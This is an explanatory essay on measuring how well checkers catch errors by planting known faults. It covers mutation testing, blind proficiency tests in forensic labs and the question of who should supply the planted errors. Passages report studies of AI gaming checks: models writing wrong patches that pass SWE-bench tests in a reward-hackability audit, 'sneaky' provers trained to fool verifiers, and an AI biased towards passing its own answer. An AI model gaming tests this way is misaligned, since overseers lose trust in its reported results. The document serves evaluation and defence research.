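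Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) replied in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that fixing suite size makes a high correlation impossible for many faults. Four of the eight researchers had worked on the 2014 study, but their argument is mathematical and easy to check. In one example, 91% of random suites containing a tenth of the available tests detected a particular compiler fault. Because nearly all the suites had the same outcome, the correlation could not have exceeded 0.56 even if every suite that found the fault had a higher mutation score than every suite that missed it. At this suite size, the maximum possible correlation was below 0.1 for 15% of the faults.

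They also found a fault that only one test in the pool could detect. For this fault, the correlation was 0.39 when suites varied in size and between 0.57 and 0.70 when they did not. If size had been producing the correlation, holding size constant should have weakened the correlation.

This reply undermines the figures of 0.05 to 0.20 as evidence that mutants have little to do with bugs. It doesn't affect another result from Papadakis and colleagues, that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real fault. Most faults had at least one mutant that tests caught in nearly the same cases as the fault, but there were also hundreds of irrelevant mutants, and a mutation score counts them all equally.

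The two teams agree more than their titles suggest. Papadakis and colleagues found that, for most faults, the top 10% of suites by mutation score detected the fault significantly more often than random suites of the same size. For these faults, the improvement averaged 11% in the Java programs and 46% in the C programs. Chen and colleagues built suites one test at a time and found that choosing tests by the mutants they killed worked better than choosing at random. The best method was to add tests that reached new lines until no such tests remained, and then add tests that killed more mutants.

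Neither study offers a way to convert a mutation score into a share of real bugs, so a suite that kills 90% of mutants may detect more than 90% of real bugs or far fewer. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) still calls the score a contested proxy. In its experiments, one set of tests scored 41%, but only 26% when the count included mutants in code that no test ran.

### High-priority bugs at Google

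Petrović and colleagues looked for coupling in 1,502 bugs that Google's developers had marked as high priority. They made every mutant their system allowed on the lines each fix changed, almost 400,000 in total. They called a bug coupled if some mutant survived the tests in the faulty version but was killed by the tests that came with the fix. This was true of 1,043 bugs, which they report as 70%.

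The figure is close to the 73% in the earlier study, but the condition at Google is stricter in one respect, because a mutant counted only if it existed in both the faulty and the corrected program. Just and colleagues made their mutants from the corrected program. If the bug was a missing line, a mutant could recreate it by deleting that line again. A tester who has only the faulty program cannot make that mutant.

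Petrović and colleagues conclude that mutation testing would have reported a useful surviving mutant when the developer introduced the bug, and that this report could have prevented the bug. But that would have happened only if the test written to kill the mutant had also exposed the bug, and a developer who trusts the faulty code may instead write a test that expects the faulty behavior.

The researchers inspected 50 of the 459 uncoupled bugs. A better or wider set of changes could have helped with 27, but no obvious change would have worked for the other 23, some of which were subtle configuration errors. If the 50 are typical, about 14% of all the bugs could not have been coupled to any mutant, compared with 17% of the faults in the 2014 study.

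### Looking like a bug and being caught like one

A planted error can be useful even if it looks nothing like a real one. Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021), in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, tried to recreate 397 real bugs by applying one mutation after another to the corrected code. They concluded that programmers write code that is nearly right, but the common mutations cannot reliably reproduce the bugs, mainly because they do not add new method calls or blocks of code. Yet for about seven in ten real bugs, the other studies found a mutant that the same test detects.

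*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) uses two separate measures of how similarly tests detect planted and real faults in neural networks. Coupling strength is the extent to which the tests that detect a planted fault also detect the real one. Intersection over union compares the tests that detect both faults with the tests that detect either.

Suppose a program has ten tests. Two of them kill a certain mutant, and four, including those two, detect a real bug. Every test that kills the mutant also detects the bug, so the coupling strength is 100%, but the intersection over union is only 2 out of 4, or 50%. A programmer who writes a test to kill this mutant is likely to catch the bug as well. But a test chosen at random has a 20% chance of killing the mutant and a 40% chance of detecting the bug, so the mutant's rejection rate is half the bug's.

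Most of the evidence for the coupling effect concerns the first of these relations. It supports using surviving mutants to improve a test suite much more strongly than it supports treating the mutation score as a detection rate for real bugs.

*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) graded how strongly 32,002 mutants were coupled to 144 real faults. Only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, although about half the faults had at least one such mutant.

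### Requirements that are missing or misread

The coupling effect depends on the program being nearly right, and a program that omits a requirement is not. Suppose the function that accepts people aged 18 or over should also check that they live in the country. If the programmer forgot this check, no change to a comparison or a number in the code will produce a fault that involves residence. Tests at ages 17 and 18 can kill every mutant and still not reveal that the function wrongly accepts a 30-year-old who lives abroad.

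A misread specification causes the same problem. Petrović and colleagues write that mutation testing can help show whether an algorithm is correctly implemented, but not whether it is the correct algorithm.

The risk is particularly high when an AI system supplies both the answer and the test. Suppose the system is asked for a median function and writes one that counts repeated values only once. It proposes the list 9, 1, 2 as a test, and this test rejects both of the faulty functions planted earlier. But on the list 1, 1, 1, 5, 9, the system's function returns 5 instead of 1. The test cannot reveal this misunderstanding because its list has no repeated values, and neither can planted errors that are small variations on the system's own code. Someone has to reread the request and look for other ways it could be misunderstood.

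### Bounds that hold for every wrong answer

For some tasks, one can prove an upper limit on the false-pass rate without planting any errors. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider a person deciding whether to accept a language model's claim. Suppose the claim is that a conference schedule satisfies 20 requirements, and the person picks one at random to check. If the schedule breaks any of them, the check has at least a 1 in 20 chance of finding a violation, whatever kind of mistake the model made.

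One such check is very weak, and with only 20 requirements it would be easier to check them all. The approach is more useful when checking everything takes a lot of work. Suppose a model gives C as the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B. In Rūsiņš Freivalds's test, the checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ with probability at least one half. After five independent rounds, a wrong C has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing.

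This bound needs no assumption about which errors are common. Zhang and colleagues point out that guarantees from testing a checker on labelled examples, by contrast, depend on how well the examples represent the cases met in use. Their own guarantee requires that the person carry out the checks correctly, or at least make mistakes at a known rate, and that the model be unable to predict the random choices. The test also covers only the claim as stated, so if the model has multiplied the wrong tables correctly, the answer will pass.

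Few of the answers people want from AI systems have this structure. For example, checking randomly chosen sentences in an essay doesn't give a known chance of exposing a false conclusion, because the fault may lie in something the essay leaves out.

### Weber's detectors

Philosophers and sociologists of science have argued over the same problem in physics. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected gravitational waves, tiny disturbances in space predicted by Einstein's theory. His detectors were heavy aluminium bars that would ring very faintly when a wave passed. He counted how often two widely separated bars rang together, and the count was higher than he expected by chance. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing, and by the mid-1970s almost all of them had rejected his claim.

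In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins argued that experiments alone could not have settled the dispute over gravitational waves. A good detector finds gravitational waves if they are there and finds none if they are not. To tell whether a detector was good, physicists had to know whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, which they could learn only with a good detector. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress.

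Experimenters could try to solve this problem by calibrating the detector. They could give its bar a small electrical push of known energy and see whether the apparatus registered it, much as a tester plants an error. Weber's critics did this and found that their apparatus could detect the pulses and that his method of analysis was worse at detecting them. Collins replied that this kind of calibration assumes the substitute signal affects the detector in nearly the same way as the real one. Weber could accept that his method was worse at finding the pulses and still maintain that it was better at finding gravitational waves.

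In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994), the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that experimenters can often defend a calibration with independent arguments. For instance, if a spectrometer correctly measures hydrogen's known wavelengths of light, that is a good reason to trust it on another gas, because it responds to light in the same way whatever the source. Franklin agreed that calibration alone was not decisive in Weber's case, but the critics had other evidence. They analysed their own data with Weber's method as well as theirs. If his method was better at finding real waves, a signal should have appeared, but none did.

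Weber's procedure had also failed what amounted to a negative control. He had reported that his detector and one in another laboratory registered events at the same time more often than chance would explain. But the two laboratories had recorded times in different time zones, so he had been comparing events about four hours apart. No gravitational wave could have caused those coincidences. This evidence against his analysis does not depend on whether an electrical pulse resembles a gravitational wave.

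Collins is right that a successful calibration does not by itself show that the substitute resembles the real signal. Likewise, catching planted errors, however many, does not by itself show that they resemble real ones. But the resemblance need not be a mere convention. The critics' second analysis tested one way in which pulses and waves might differ, though it could not rule out every other difference, such as a form of signal that both methods would miss. Franklin's case is strongest where there is a theory of how the instrument works, or where there are real cases to compare with the substitutes.

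Software engineers have a stock of real errors in their records of fixed bugs. They also have something close to a theory of when planted errors can stand in for real ones. A test suite responds only to what a program does, so it must give the same verdict on a planted fault and a natural one that produce the same behaviour. Human reviewers and language models may also react to traces of editing, so when they do the checking, the tester has to show that the planted errors resemble real ones in more than their effects.

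### What follows from one pass and from many rejections

A checker that accepts even one planted error has a gap. This inference requires no sampling and no assumption that planted errors resemble real ones. A test suite that passes the mutant with the condition "at least 17" would accept a program that lets in 17-year-olds, however unlikely a programmer is to write that condition. Resemblance does matter for estimating a detection rate. Wang and colleagues, who use language models to write mutants, say that only mutants resembling real bugs give meaningful insight into what a test suite can detect, which is too strong a claim when the aim is to find gaps.

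A planted answer has to be wrong. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* examined 65 mutants that an extended set of tests had missed. Nine behaved exactly like the correct program. Another 49 had serious bugs in unusual cases, such as counting how often an empty string occurs in a text. The remaining seven were wrong only on one reading of an unclear task. For example, one task was to merge three dictionaries, but it did not specify which value to keep when two of them contain the same key.

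If a checker accepts a planted error once, that shows it can miss this kind of error, but not how often real errors will get past it in the same way. If the checker is a person or a model whose verdicts vary, the tester also needs to repeat the trial to find out whether the checker accepts this error rarely or nearly always.

Many rejections support a much narrower conclusion, about only the kinds of error that the tester planted. Suppose a test suite kills all of 300 independent mutants. Its false-pass rate on faults of this sort is then probably below 1%. If 30% of real bugs have no counterpart among the mutants, as in Google's study, the formula given earlier yields a worst-case false-pass rate for all bugs of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3, or about 31%. The true rate may be far lower, since tests often catch bugs that no mutant resembles. But killing another 2,700 mutants of the same kinds would reduce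 the worst case only to about 30%, so the tester would do better to plant new kinds of error.

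## Who should supply the planted errors?

A test that runs a median function on the list 9, 1, 2 will reject a function that returns the mean or one that skips sorting. It will accept a function that always returns 2 or one that sorts the list and always returns the second element. Suppose these were the only four kinds of error, and three people each planted some to find out how good the test is.

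| How the supplier chooses | Errors planted | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the test to look good | mean, missing sort | 100% |
| Draws evenly from all kinds | all four | 50% |
| Searches for errors that pass | always 2, second element | 0% |

The test is the same in every row, so a reader can't interpret its rejection rate without knowing what the supplier knew and wanted. The even draw can also mislead. If 70% of real mistakes were missing sorts and the other three kinds made up 10% each, the test would reject 80% of real mistakes, not the 50% it rejects in the even draw.

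A supplier who wants a good result would plant only errors the test catches, and so would report 100% detection for any test that catches anything at all. A supplier who searches for errors that pass the test can show that it has a gap, but not how often it would miss real errors. If a capable and persistent search found no errors that pass, that would be much better evidence for the test than the first supplier's 100%, because such a search would probably have found a gap if there was one.

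### The same tests with different suppliers

*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* comes close to making this comparison. It uses 164 HumanEval problems and 378 MBPP problems, each with a correct solution and a few tests. Five language models wrote one mutant per problem, once with the tests in view and once without. The rule-based tool mutmut made several mutants for each problem.

The table gives the share of runnable mutants that the original tests rejected. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most successful of the five models.

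| Supplier | Rejected, HumanEval | Rejected, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| mutmut | 83% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests hidden | 87% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests shown | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Most of the mutants that Gemini wrote with the tests in view were real faults that those tests missed. For HumanEval, 144 of 164 (88%) passed the original tests but failed a much larger set, as did 299 of 378 (79%) for MBPP. When Gemini could not see the tests, only 12% and 23% of its mutants did so. For mutmut, the figures were 4% and 6%.

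Seeing the tests was not enough by itself. GPT 4.1 Mini, a weaker model, succeeded on only 32% of the HumanEval problems with the tests in view. An earlier study also included the tests in one of its prompts, and the mutants were slightly worse than when the tests were left out. The researchers suspect this happened because nobody had told that model to write mutants that pass the tests.

Hiding the tests also doesn't help for long if the supplier learns the verdicts. In a further experiment, Gemini could try up to twice more after a failure, and the researchers told it which input had exposed the fault. Its success rate on HumanEval with hidden tests rose from 12% to 84%. An estimate of how often a test rejects a certain kind of error should therefore use errors that the supplier has not revised in response to the test's verdicts.

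These were short functions, averaging about eight tests each in HumanEval and three in MBPP. A model searching for gaps would find fewer in a thorough test suite.

### Six possible suppliers

| Supplier | Knowledge of the subject | Knowledge of the test | Incentive | Cost | Certainty that its errors are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that gave the answer | good, except where it has misunderstood | complete if it proposed the test | may favour a pass | low | low without an outside check |
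| Author of the test | good | complete | favours a high rejection rate | moderate | fairly high |
| Mechanical generator | none | none | none | very low | moderate, since some mutants are equivalent |
| Independent experts | best | none unless someone shows them | depends on how they are paid | highest | high, but experts disagree |
| Rival model rewarded for wrong answers that pass | varies | grows with each verdict | favours finding gaps | high to train, then low | depends on who decides what is wrong |
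| Archive of past mistakes | real cases | none | none | low once it exists | high if someone confirmed the correction |

When an AI system proposes the test of its own answer, it acts as both of the first two suppliers. It knows the test completely and may have a reason to plant only errors that avoid the test's gaps.

The test's author can unintentionally produce a figure that makes the test look better than it is. Someone who has thought of only two errors, computing the mean and forgetting to sort, will choose a list that exposes both and then plant those same two errors.

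A mechanical generator does not have this problem, but it has no information about which mistakes are likely. It can also be slower than a language model at finding gaps. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, the mechanical generator mutmut took 2.4 seconds per HumanEval mutant, while the model GPT 5.1 Codex Mini took about 30. But a smaller share of mutmut's mutants revealed a gap, so it took 54 seconds for each one that did, compared with 37 for the model.

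### The case for asking the AI that gave the answer

The system that answered a question may be best placed to identify likely mistakes. It may have tried another reading of the question or another formula before settling on its answer, and an outsider would have to guess at these alternatives. On a specialised subject, few people may be able to write a wrong answer that an expert would take seriously.

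The system under test can also supply its own natural errors. If a tester asks it the same question a hundred times and 15 of the answers are wrong, those 15 are real mistakes. The tester doesn't have to wonder whether they resemble the errors that matter, which is the main worry about mutants and errors written by hand.

But someone has to know which 15 are wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's wrong answers to mathematics problems by comparing its answers with a key. Of the answers marked wrong, 16.4% were right, because the key was incomplete or the comparison missed an equivalent answer. Without a key, the tester would have even less evidence of which answers are wrong.

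The system also cannot plant a mistake that it doesn't recognise as one. If it wrongly counts repeated values only once when computing a median, it will offer a function that does this as the correct answer. A system biased towards passing its own answer can also leave out the errors that its test would miss.

A sensible compromise is to accept the system's errors but give more weight to the ones its test misses. An error that the test accepts shows a gap in the test, however the system chose it. If the test rejects every error, that is only weak evidence that it works, because a system biased towards errors its test can catch would produce the same result. Testers lose little by including these errors as long as they count them separately and also use errors from other suppliers.

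### Rivals that look for gaps

Someone can prompt or train a rival model to find wrong answers that pass. In *Test vs Mutant*, one language model writes tests for a Java program and another writes mutants, each changing a single line. The mutant-writing model concentrates on lines that no test runs and lines where earlier mutants survived. The test-writing model then receives a description of each surviving mutant and writes a test to kill it. The test-writing model always has the last turn, so that every surviving mutant gets a response.

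The researchers measured the finished tests on 200 real bugs. With one of DeepSeek's models, the tests found 66.6% of the bugs, compared with 61.4% for HITS, the best rival method. Across two models, only the tests from the contest found the bug in 95 cases, and only HITS found it in 57.

To find out what the mutants contributed, they changed parts of the method and repeated it on 50 bugs with another model.

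| What the model writing tests received | Real bugs found |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of surviving mutants written by a model | 54% |
| Descriptions of surviving mutants from a rule-based tool | 46% |
| News that mutants had survived, without details | 40% |
| Lines that no test had run, and no mutants | 34% |
| No feedback | 26% |

The two sources of mutants differ by four bugs out of 50, which could easily be chance. The larger differences suggest that it helps to show a test writer the particular errors that went undetected.

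The researchers gave both models only the corrected programs, and ran the tests on the versions with real bugs after the contest. A model that wrote easy mutants could therefore make the tests worse, but it could not raise the reported figure. This design does not show how well the method works on programs that are wrong from the start, as an AI system's answer may be.

### Training a model to be convincingly wrong

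Prover–verifier games make the supplier's incentive explicit. A prover model writes solutions, and a weaker verifier model estimates how likely each one is to be correct. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained provers in two roles on school mathematics. They rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it.

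Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, changed the helpful role. One model solves the problem, and a second rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check, keeping the same final answer. The sneaky role remains. The sneaky model sees the right answer so that it can avoid it, and it writes four solutions at a time. It receives

- −2 if the final answer is right;
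- −2 if the answer is wrong but the verifier finds the solution no more convincing than the average of the four;
- otherwise, a positive reward that grows with how far the verifier's rating is above the average.

An answer key determines whether the final answer is wrong. Without it, the sneaky model could earn rewards by writing correct solutions, and the verifier would learn to reject them.

After each round, Kim and Lee trained a new verifier on solutions from all the rounds so far, with most weight on the latest. In the second round, the sneaky model needed more training before it found convincing wrong solutions, which suggests the verifier had become harder to fool. The experiment was small, with two rounds and a verifier of 1.5 billion parameters.

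They also prove that at the game's equilibrium, the verifier gives no credit to any wrong solution. The proof assumes that the sneaky model finds every wrong solution the verifier would accept. A trained model searches only a small part of the possibilities, so how much we can learn from its failure to fool a verifier depends on how thoroughly it searched.

Making solutions easy to check can lower accuracy. Kim and Lee report that Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover solved 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee's own version avoided this loss, with accuracy of 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

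### How much depends on persistence

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured the effect of using a stronger supplier or having the same one search again. The audit used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an AI system has to fix a real bug and is graded by the project's tests. Rajan asked Anthropic's models for incorrect patches that passed the tests.

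Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%). The newer Sonnet 5.5 found one for 28 tasks in its first run and for 35 over three runs. A tester who stopped after one run would have missed seven tasks whose tests the same model got past in later runs.

Sonnet 5.5 found it much easier to write a wrong fix that passed when it had seen up to 30 lines of the reference fix, the correction that the project's developers had made. It succeeded on an average of 57.8% of the tasks per run with the reference fix and 32.0% without it.

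Some of the patches that were supposed to be wrong were correct. Of the 91 passing patches that Sonnet 5.5 wrote without seeing the reference fix, 28 (31%) were copies of it. The model may have memorised the fixes during training or independently arrived at the shortest solution. The first version of the audit reported 14 vulnerable tasks for Sonnet 4 instead of 11 because it counted three tasks where the only passing patches were the reference fix. Gupta and Joshi's review still gives the first version's rate, 28.5%.

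Even the corrected figures may include acceptable patches, since a patch can behave differently from the reference fix and still solve the problem. A person read only the patches from Sonnet 4, and counting just the ones that person judged wrong lowers the number of vulnerable tasks to 8. Nobody read the 179 patches from Sonnet 5.5 that differed from the reference.

A determined search can also miss gaps that a mechanical generator finds. Rajan took the correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, damaged them in simple ways such as rescaling or shuffling, and ran the 780 damaged outputs through the tasks' graders. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. Single attempts by a language model had found none of these gaps. An AI agent with up to an hour per task had finished four of the five tasks and missed the gap in each. The agent was looking for shortcuts to a pass, whereas the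 mechanical changes revealed fields that the grader never read and tolerances that were too wide.

### Experts and archives

Experts can write errors that require real knowledge of a subject, and explain what is wrong with them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five collections of correct and flawed solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, and a mixture of law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Experts wrote the flawed solutions to the graduate-level science questions, while language models introduced the flaws in the mathematics collection. Clinicians identified the medical errors, which models had made on their own when answering difficult exam questions.

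This work is slow and expensive, and not all of the resulting items are usable. The annotators marked 222 of the 319 medical items and 120 of the 192 Lojban items as reliable, meaning that the question and its possible answers were unambiguous.

One expert's opinion is also a poor standard. When a single clinician reviewed the flawed medical solutions, the clinician's account of the error matched the reference description only 34% of the time, compared with 80% for the best model. Recchia and colleagues based the reference descriptions on the views of several clinicians, and they point out that a group of clinicians might have done better than the one they tested.

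Experts can mark flawed reasoning even when the conclusion is right. An answer key, like the one in Kim and Lee's game, would count such solutions as correct. The programming collection includes arguments about whether a program works. The best model correctly explained what was wrong with 77% of the flawed arguments overall, but with only 40% of those with the right verdict about the program. For human experts, the figures were 60% and 26%.

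In 2024, OpenAI used hand-planted errors to train CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code. People inserted bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had found it while reviewing the code. As with *FindTheFlaws*, the mistakes people insert may differ from those a model makes. Recchia and colleagues add that neither kind necessarily resembles the errors of a model trying to deceive its checker.

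An archive, such as a software project's record of fixed bugs, avoids this artificiality, at least for the kinds of mistakes people have already discovered. But a language model may have been trained on a public archive. A test the model writes may then catch an old bug because the model memorized the fix, and its score will overstate how well it would do on a new bug.

*Test vs Mutant* tried to limit this problem by adding 47 bugs from projects that had joined a public collection after the model's training data ended. Its tests found 66% of them. Some of those bugs were older than the collection, so the paper also used 12 Python bugs reported after the training cut-off, and its tests found 11 of them.

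For a new kind of question, there may be no archive. A laboratory that has just started using an AI system to design experiments has no record of the system's past mistakes and will have to begin one.

### Errors that the supplier and the checker both overlook

Suppose that answers can go wrong in 20 ways and a checker misses four of them. A supplier that thinks of ten of the 20 at random has only about a 4% chance of overlooking all four, but one with the same blind spots as the checker will always overlook them. The checker will then reject every error from that supplier, however many are planted.

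There is evidence that language models do share blind spots. Gupta and Joshi cite Kohli's finding that the errors of nine leading models, acting as judges, were so closely correlated that the panel was worth about two independent votes. One common formula for the effective number of votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)·r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. By this formula, nine judges are worth two if r is about 0.44.

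The finding is about judges that make the same wrong decisions, so it applies only indirectly to suppliers of planted errors. A model might miss an error in someone else's work and still be able to plant a similar one when asked. But if a model misreads a question, its answers and its planted errors will both be based on that misreading, and another model that misreads the question the same way won't notice.

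Using a different model is better than using another copy of the same one, but it doesn't guarantee independence. In Litvak's study of psychology papers, running one model three times found no new errors, while combining different systems did. In Rajan's audit, models from a single family wrote the incorrect patches, wrote new tests to catch them and judged whether those tests worked. Mechanical changes, old bugs and people with different training are less likely to share the checker's gaps, which is a reason to use them even where a language model produces more convincing errors.

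### Who checks the supplier?

A planted error is useful only if it is actually an error, so someone has to check the supplier's work. If that requires a second checker, that checker may also need to be tested with planted errors, and so on indefinitely.

The regress is a real difficulty when language models do all the checking. In Rajan's audit, a model wrote tests to repair weak test suites, and 62% of those tests rejected the known correct solution. A judging model also decided which of the new tests would stop the wrong patches. Rajan then ran the tests, and the judge had been right in 31 of the 61 cases where running them gave an answer.

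A larger or stricter test suite can still fail a correct patch. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. The project's researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where a new test depended on a particular behaviour of the reference fix. A correct patch that behaved differently could have failed such a test, and someone relying on the test would have recorded the patch as a planted error. The researchers revised or removed these tests before using the suite. The same problem affects the mutants described above, because a larger set of tests was used to decide which of them were faults.

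The regress stops when someone can show that an answer is wrong without using the test in dispute. For example, the function that counts repeated values only once returns 5 for the list 1, 1, 1, 5, 9. The list is already in order and its middle value is 1, so anyone who knows what a median is can see that 5 is wrong. They don't need to trust the supplier, and the function's result on 9, 1, 2 doesn't matter.

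This works because it is easier to prove that an answer is wrong than that it is right. One bad output is enough to show that a program is faulty, but no number of good outputs shows that it is correct on every input. Someone checking the supplier has only to confirm the one bad output. The supplier should therefore hand over evidence with each error, which can take different forms:

- for a program, an input, the result that the task requires and the result that the program gives;
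- for an equation, the proposed solution substituted back into it;
- for a laboratory sample, a record of what went into it;
- for a summary, the passage in the source that contradicts it.

Each of these still depends on something, such as the wording of the task or an honest record, but not on the test being examined. The task's requirements also have to be clear. If a request does not say how to handle repeated values, two people may disagree about the correct result for the list 1, 1, 1, 5, 9, so the function that returns 5 is a poor planted error.

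For some answers, no evidence can settle whether they are wrong. For example, whether an essay gives too little weight to an objection is a matter of judgement. The best a tester can do in such cases is use errors that several independent experts agree on. The rejection rate then measures how the checker treats clear errors and is only weak evidence of how it treats contested ones.

### Dividing the work

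Since no supplier does well on every count in the table of suppliers, a sensible arrangement gives each one the job it is suited to:

1. The AI system gives its answer, proposes a test and lists the mistakes that it considers likely. Someone keeps a dated copy of the test, and nobody changes it until the results are in.
2. A mechanical generator, experts and an archive, if there is one, supply errors without seeing the test or its verdicts. These provide an estimated rejection rate for each kind of error.
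3. A rival model, preferably from a different developer, sees the test and its verdicts and searches for wrong answers that pass. The testers record how many attempts it made as well as what it found.
4. Someone who did not write the test confirms that each planted error is wrong, using evidence that doesn't depend on the test. The same person runs the test on an answer known to be right.
5. The testers report the results separately for each supplier. If they then improve the test, they measure it again with new errors.

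Finalizing the test before its author sees the planted errors prevents the author from fitting the test to them. Suppose the author learns that one planted function always returns 2 and adds the list 5, 7, 6, whose median is 6. The new test is better because it catches that function, but it still accepts the function that sorts the list and returns the second element. A 100% rejection rate on the errors the author had seen would hide this. The author should make such improvements after the first measurement, so the second measurement needs new errors.

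If the checker is a person or a language model, testers also have to decide whether to tell it that some answers are deliberately wrong. A fixed program gives the same verdict either way.

Researchers have tested some parts of this arrangement. *Test vs Mutant* found that tests improved when the model writing them had to respond to surviving mutants, as measured on real bugs whose faulty code neither model had seen. Rajan's audit gives good reason to run every new test on a correct answer, and to run tests on wrong answers instead of asking a model whether they would work. A judging model reported that new tests had repaired seven of eight vulnerable tasks, but only one of those seven repairs held up when Rajan ran the tests.

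None of these studies tested the whole arrangement or measured how much a rejection rate rises when the test's author sees the errors beforehand. They also don't show whether the AI that gave the answer can name likely mistakes that other suppliers would miss. Researchers could find out using questions with a reliable answer key. They would ask the AI for its answer, a test and a list of likely mistakes, collect errors from the other suppliers, and count how many of the AI's real mistakes on similar questions appear only on its list.

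## Should the checker know that errors have been planted?

A crime laboratory can give an examiner a blood sample whose alcohol content it knows, to see whether she reports the right figure. If she knows it is a test, she may repeat a measurement or consult a colleague, which she would not do on a busy day. With blind insertion, the laboratory avoids this by planting the sample among ordinary cases without telling her which one it is.

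Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of wrong answers in announced tests but 40% in ordinary work. As in the earlier example, assume 70% confidence in an answer before the check and a reviewer who passes 95% of right answers. Based on the miss rate in announced tests, a pass would raise confidence to 96%. Based on the miss rate in ordinary work, a pass would raise it only to 85%.

There is some evidence that checkers make fewer errors when they know they are being tested. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories received both announced and disguised samples. The laboratories made more false-positive and more false-negative errors on the disguised ones. If knowing about the test had only made them stricter or more lenient, it would have reduced one kind of error and increased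 the other.

A checker can know that errors are sometimes planted without knowing which cases contain them.

| What the checker knows | Example | Effect on the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about any planting | Linux maintainers in 2020 | ordinary behaviour, but without the checkers' consent |
| Some cases are planted, but not which | Houston's examiners, LIGO's scientists, airport screeners | any extra care extends to the real cases |
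| This case is planted | laboratories taking an open proficiency test | extra care may go to the test alone |

In the middle row, the programme may make checkers more careful, but they have to be equally careful with every case because any case could be a planted one. The detection rate then applies to their real work for as long as the programme continues, but only if they cannot recognise the planted cases.

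### Mock cases in a crime laboratory

Accredited forensic laboratories must take proficiency tests, which are exercises with known answers. Most are open, meaning the examiners know they are being tested, and the packaging and paperwork usually look nothing like those in a real case. According to *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023), many practitioners thought blind tests were too difficult or even impossible to run.

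The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, began running blind tests in September 2015. Its Quality Division, which is separate from the sections that do the testing, prepares most of the mock cases. For a drink-driving case, staff buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the supplier's label and pack the tubes in a standard police kit. They invent a suspect and a driving-licence number, take a genuine case number from the police records system and deliver the kit to the police property room. If the evidence needs a request from an officer, they submit it in the name of an officer who has agreed to this, then tell him so that he doesn't give the test away if an examiner rings with a question.

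The firearms tests are less independent than the others, because the firearms section's own managers fire the guns, decide what result to expect and review the examiners' conclusions. The examiners still don't know which cases are mock ones.

By the end of 2018 the laboratory had submitted 973 cases and completed 901. Forty of the completed cases were "blind verifications", in which a second examiner knows about the exercise but doesn't see the first examiner's conclusions. The other 861 were meant to pass as real, and examiners recognised 51 of them (6%) as tests.

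| Section | Mock cases completed | Recognised | A clue that gave one away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | handwriting too neat for a police officer |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | two neighbouring analysts had nearly identical samples |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | Quality Division named in the evidence record |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 | prints on a crowbar where nobody would hold it |
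| Firearms | 25 | 3 | gun from the laboratory's own collection |
| Biology, digital, audio and video | 30 | 0 | |

Analysts earn a coffee-shop gift card for spotting a mock case and pay a dollar for a wrong guess. This encourages them to report their suspicions, and the Quality Division uses their reasons to improve its disguises. Staff began to write less neatly or with the other hand, and obtained real street drugs that the police were about to destroy. Hundl and colleagues concede that the reward also made analysts "hyperaware" of the programme. The 6% is probably a minimum, since an analyst may suspect a case but not be sure enough to risk the dollar.

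Some examiners guessed correctly for bad reasons. One firearms examiner identified a mock case because the gun "smelled familiar", though she had never handled it. Measuring how well examiners can tell mock cases from real ones would also require counting the real cases they wrongly called tests.

The laboratory rated all 901 results satisfactory, but this does not mean that it found everything. In fingerprint processing, for example, an examiner who developed no prints still passed if she had used the right technique, because a touched object does not always retain a print. In one drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box on the police form asking for fingerprint work on the packaging, and the analysis made that work impossible. The laboratory added another check afterwards. An open test of drug chemistry would not have revealed this fault because it would not have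 included the police form.

The planted sample was sometimes faulty. One analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have been pure cocaine, and the Quality Division had in fact contaminated it. A reviewer who automatically marked unexpected answers wrong would have blamed the analyst for a correct result.

### When "inconclusive" counts as satisfactory

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 mock firearms cases completed between December 2015 and June 2021. Examiners compared marks on fired bullets or ejected cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. They could answer "identification", "elimination" or "inconclusive", and a second examiner had to agree.

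| What the examiners compared | Comparisons | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 194 | 184 | 10 (5%) | 0 |
| Bullets, same gun | 192 | 83 | 109 (57%) | 0 |
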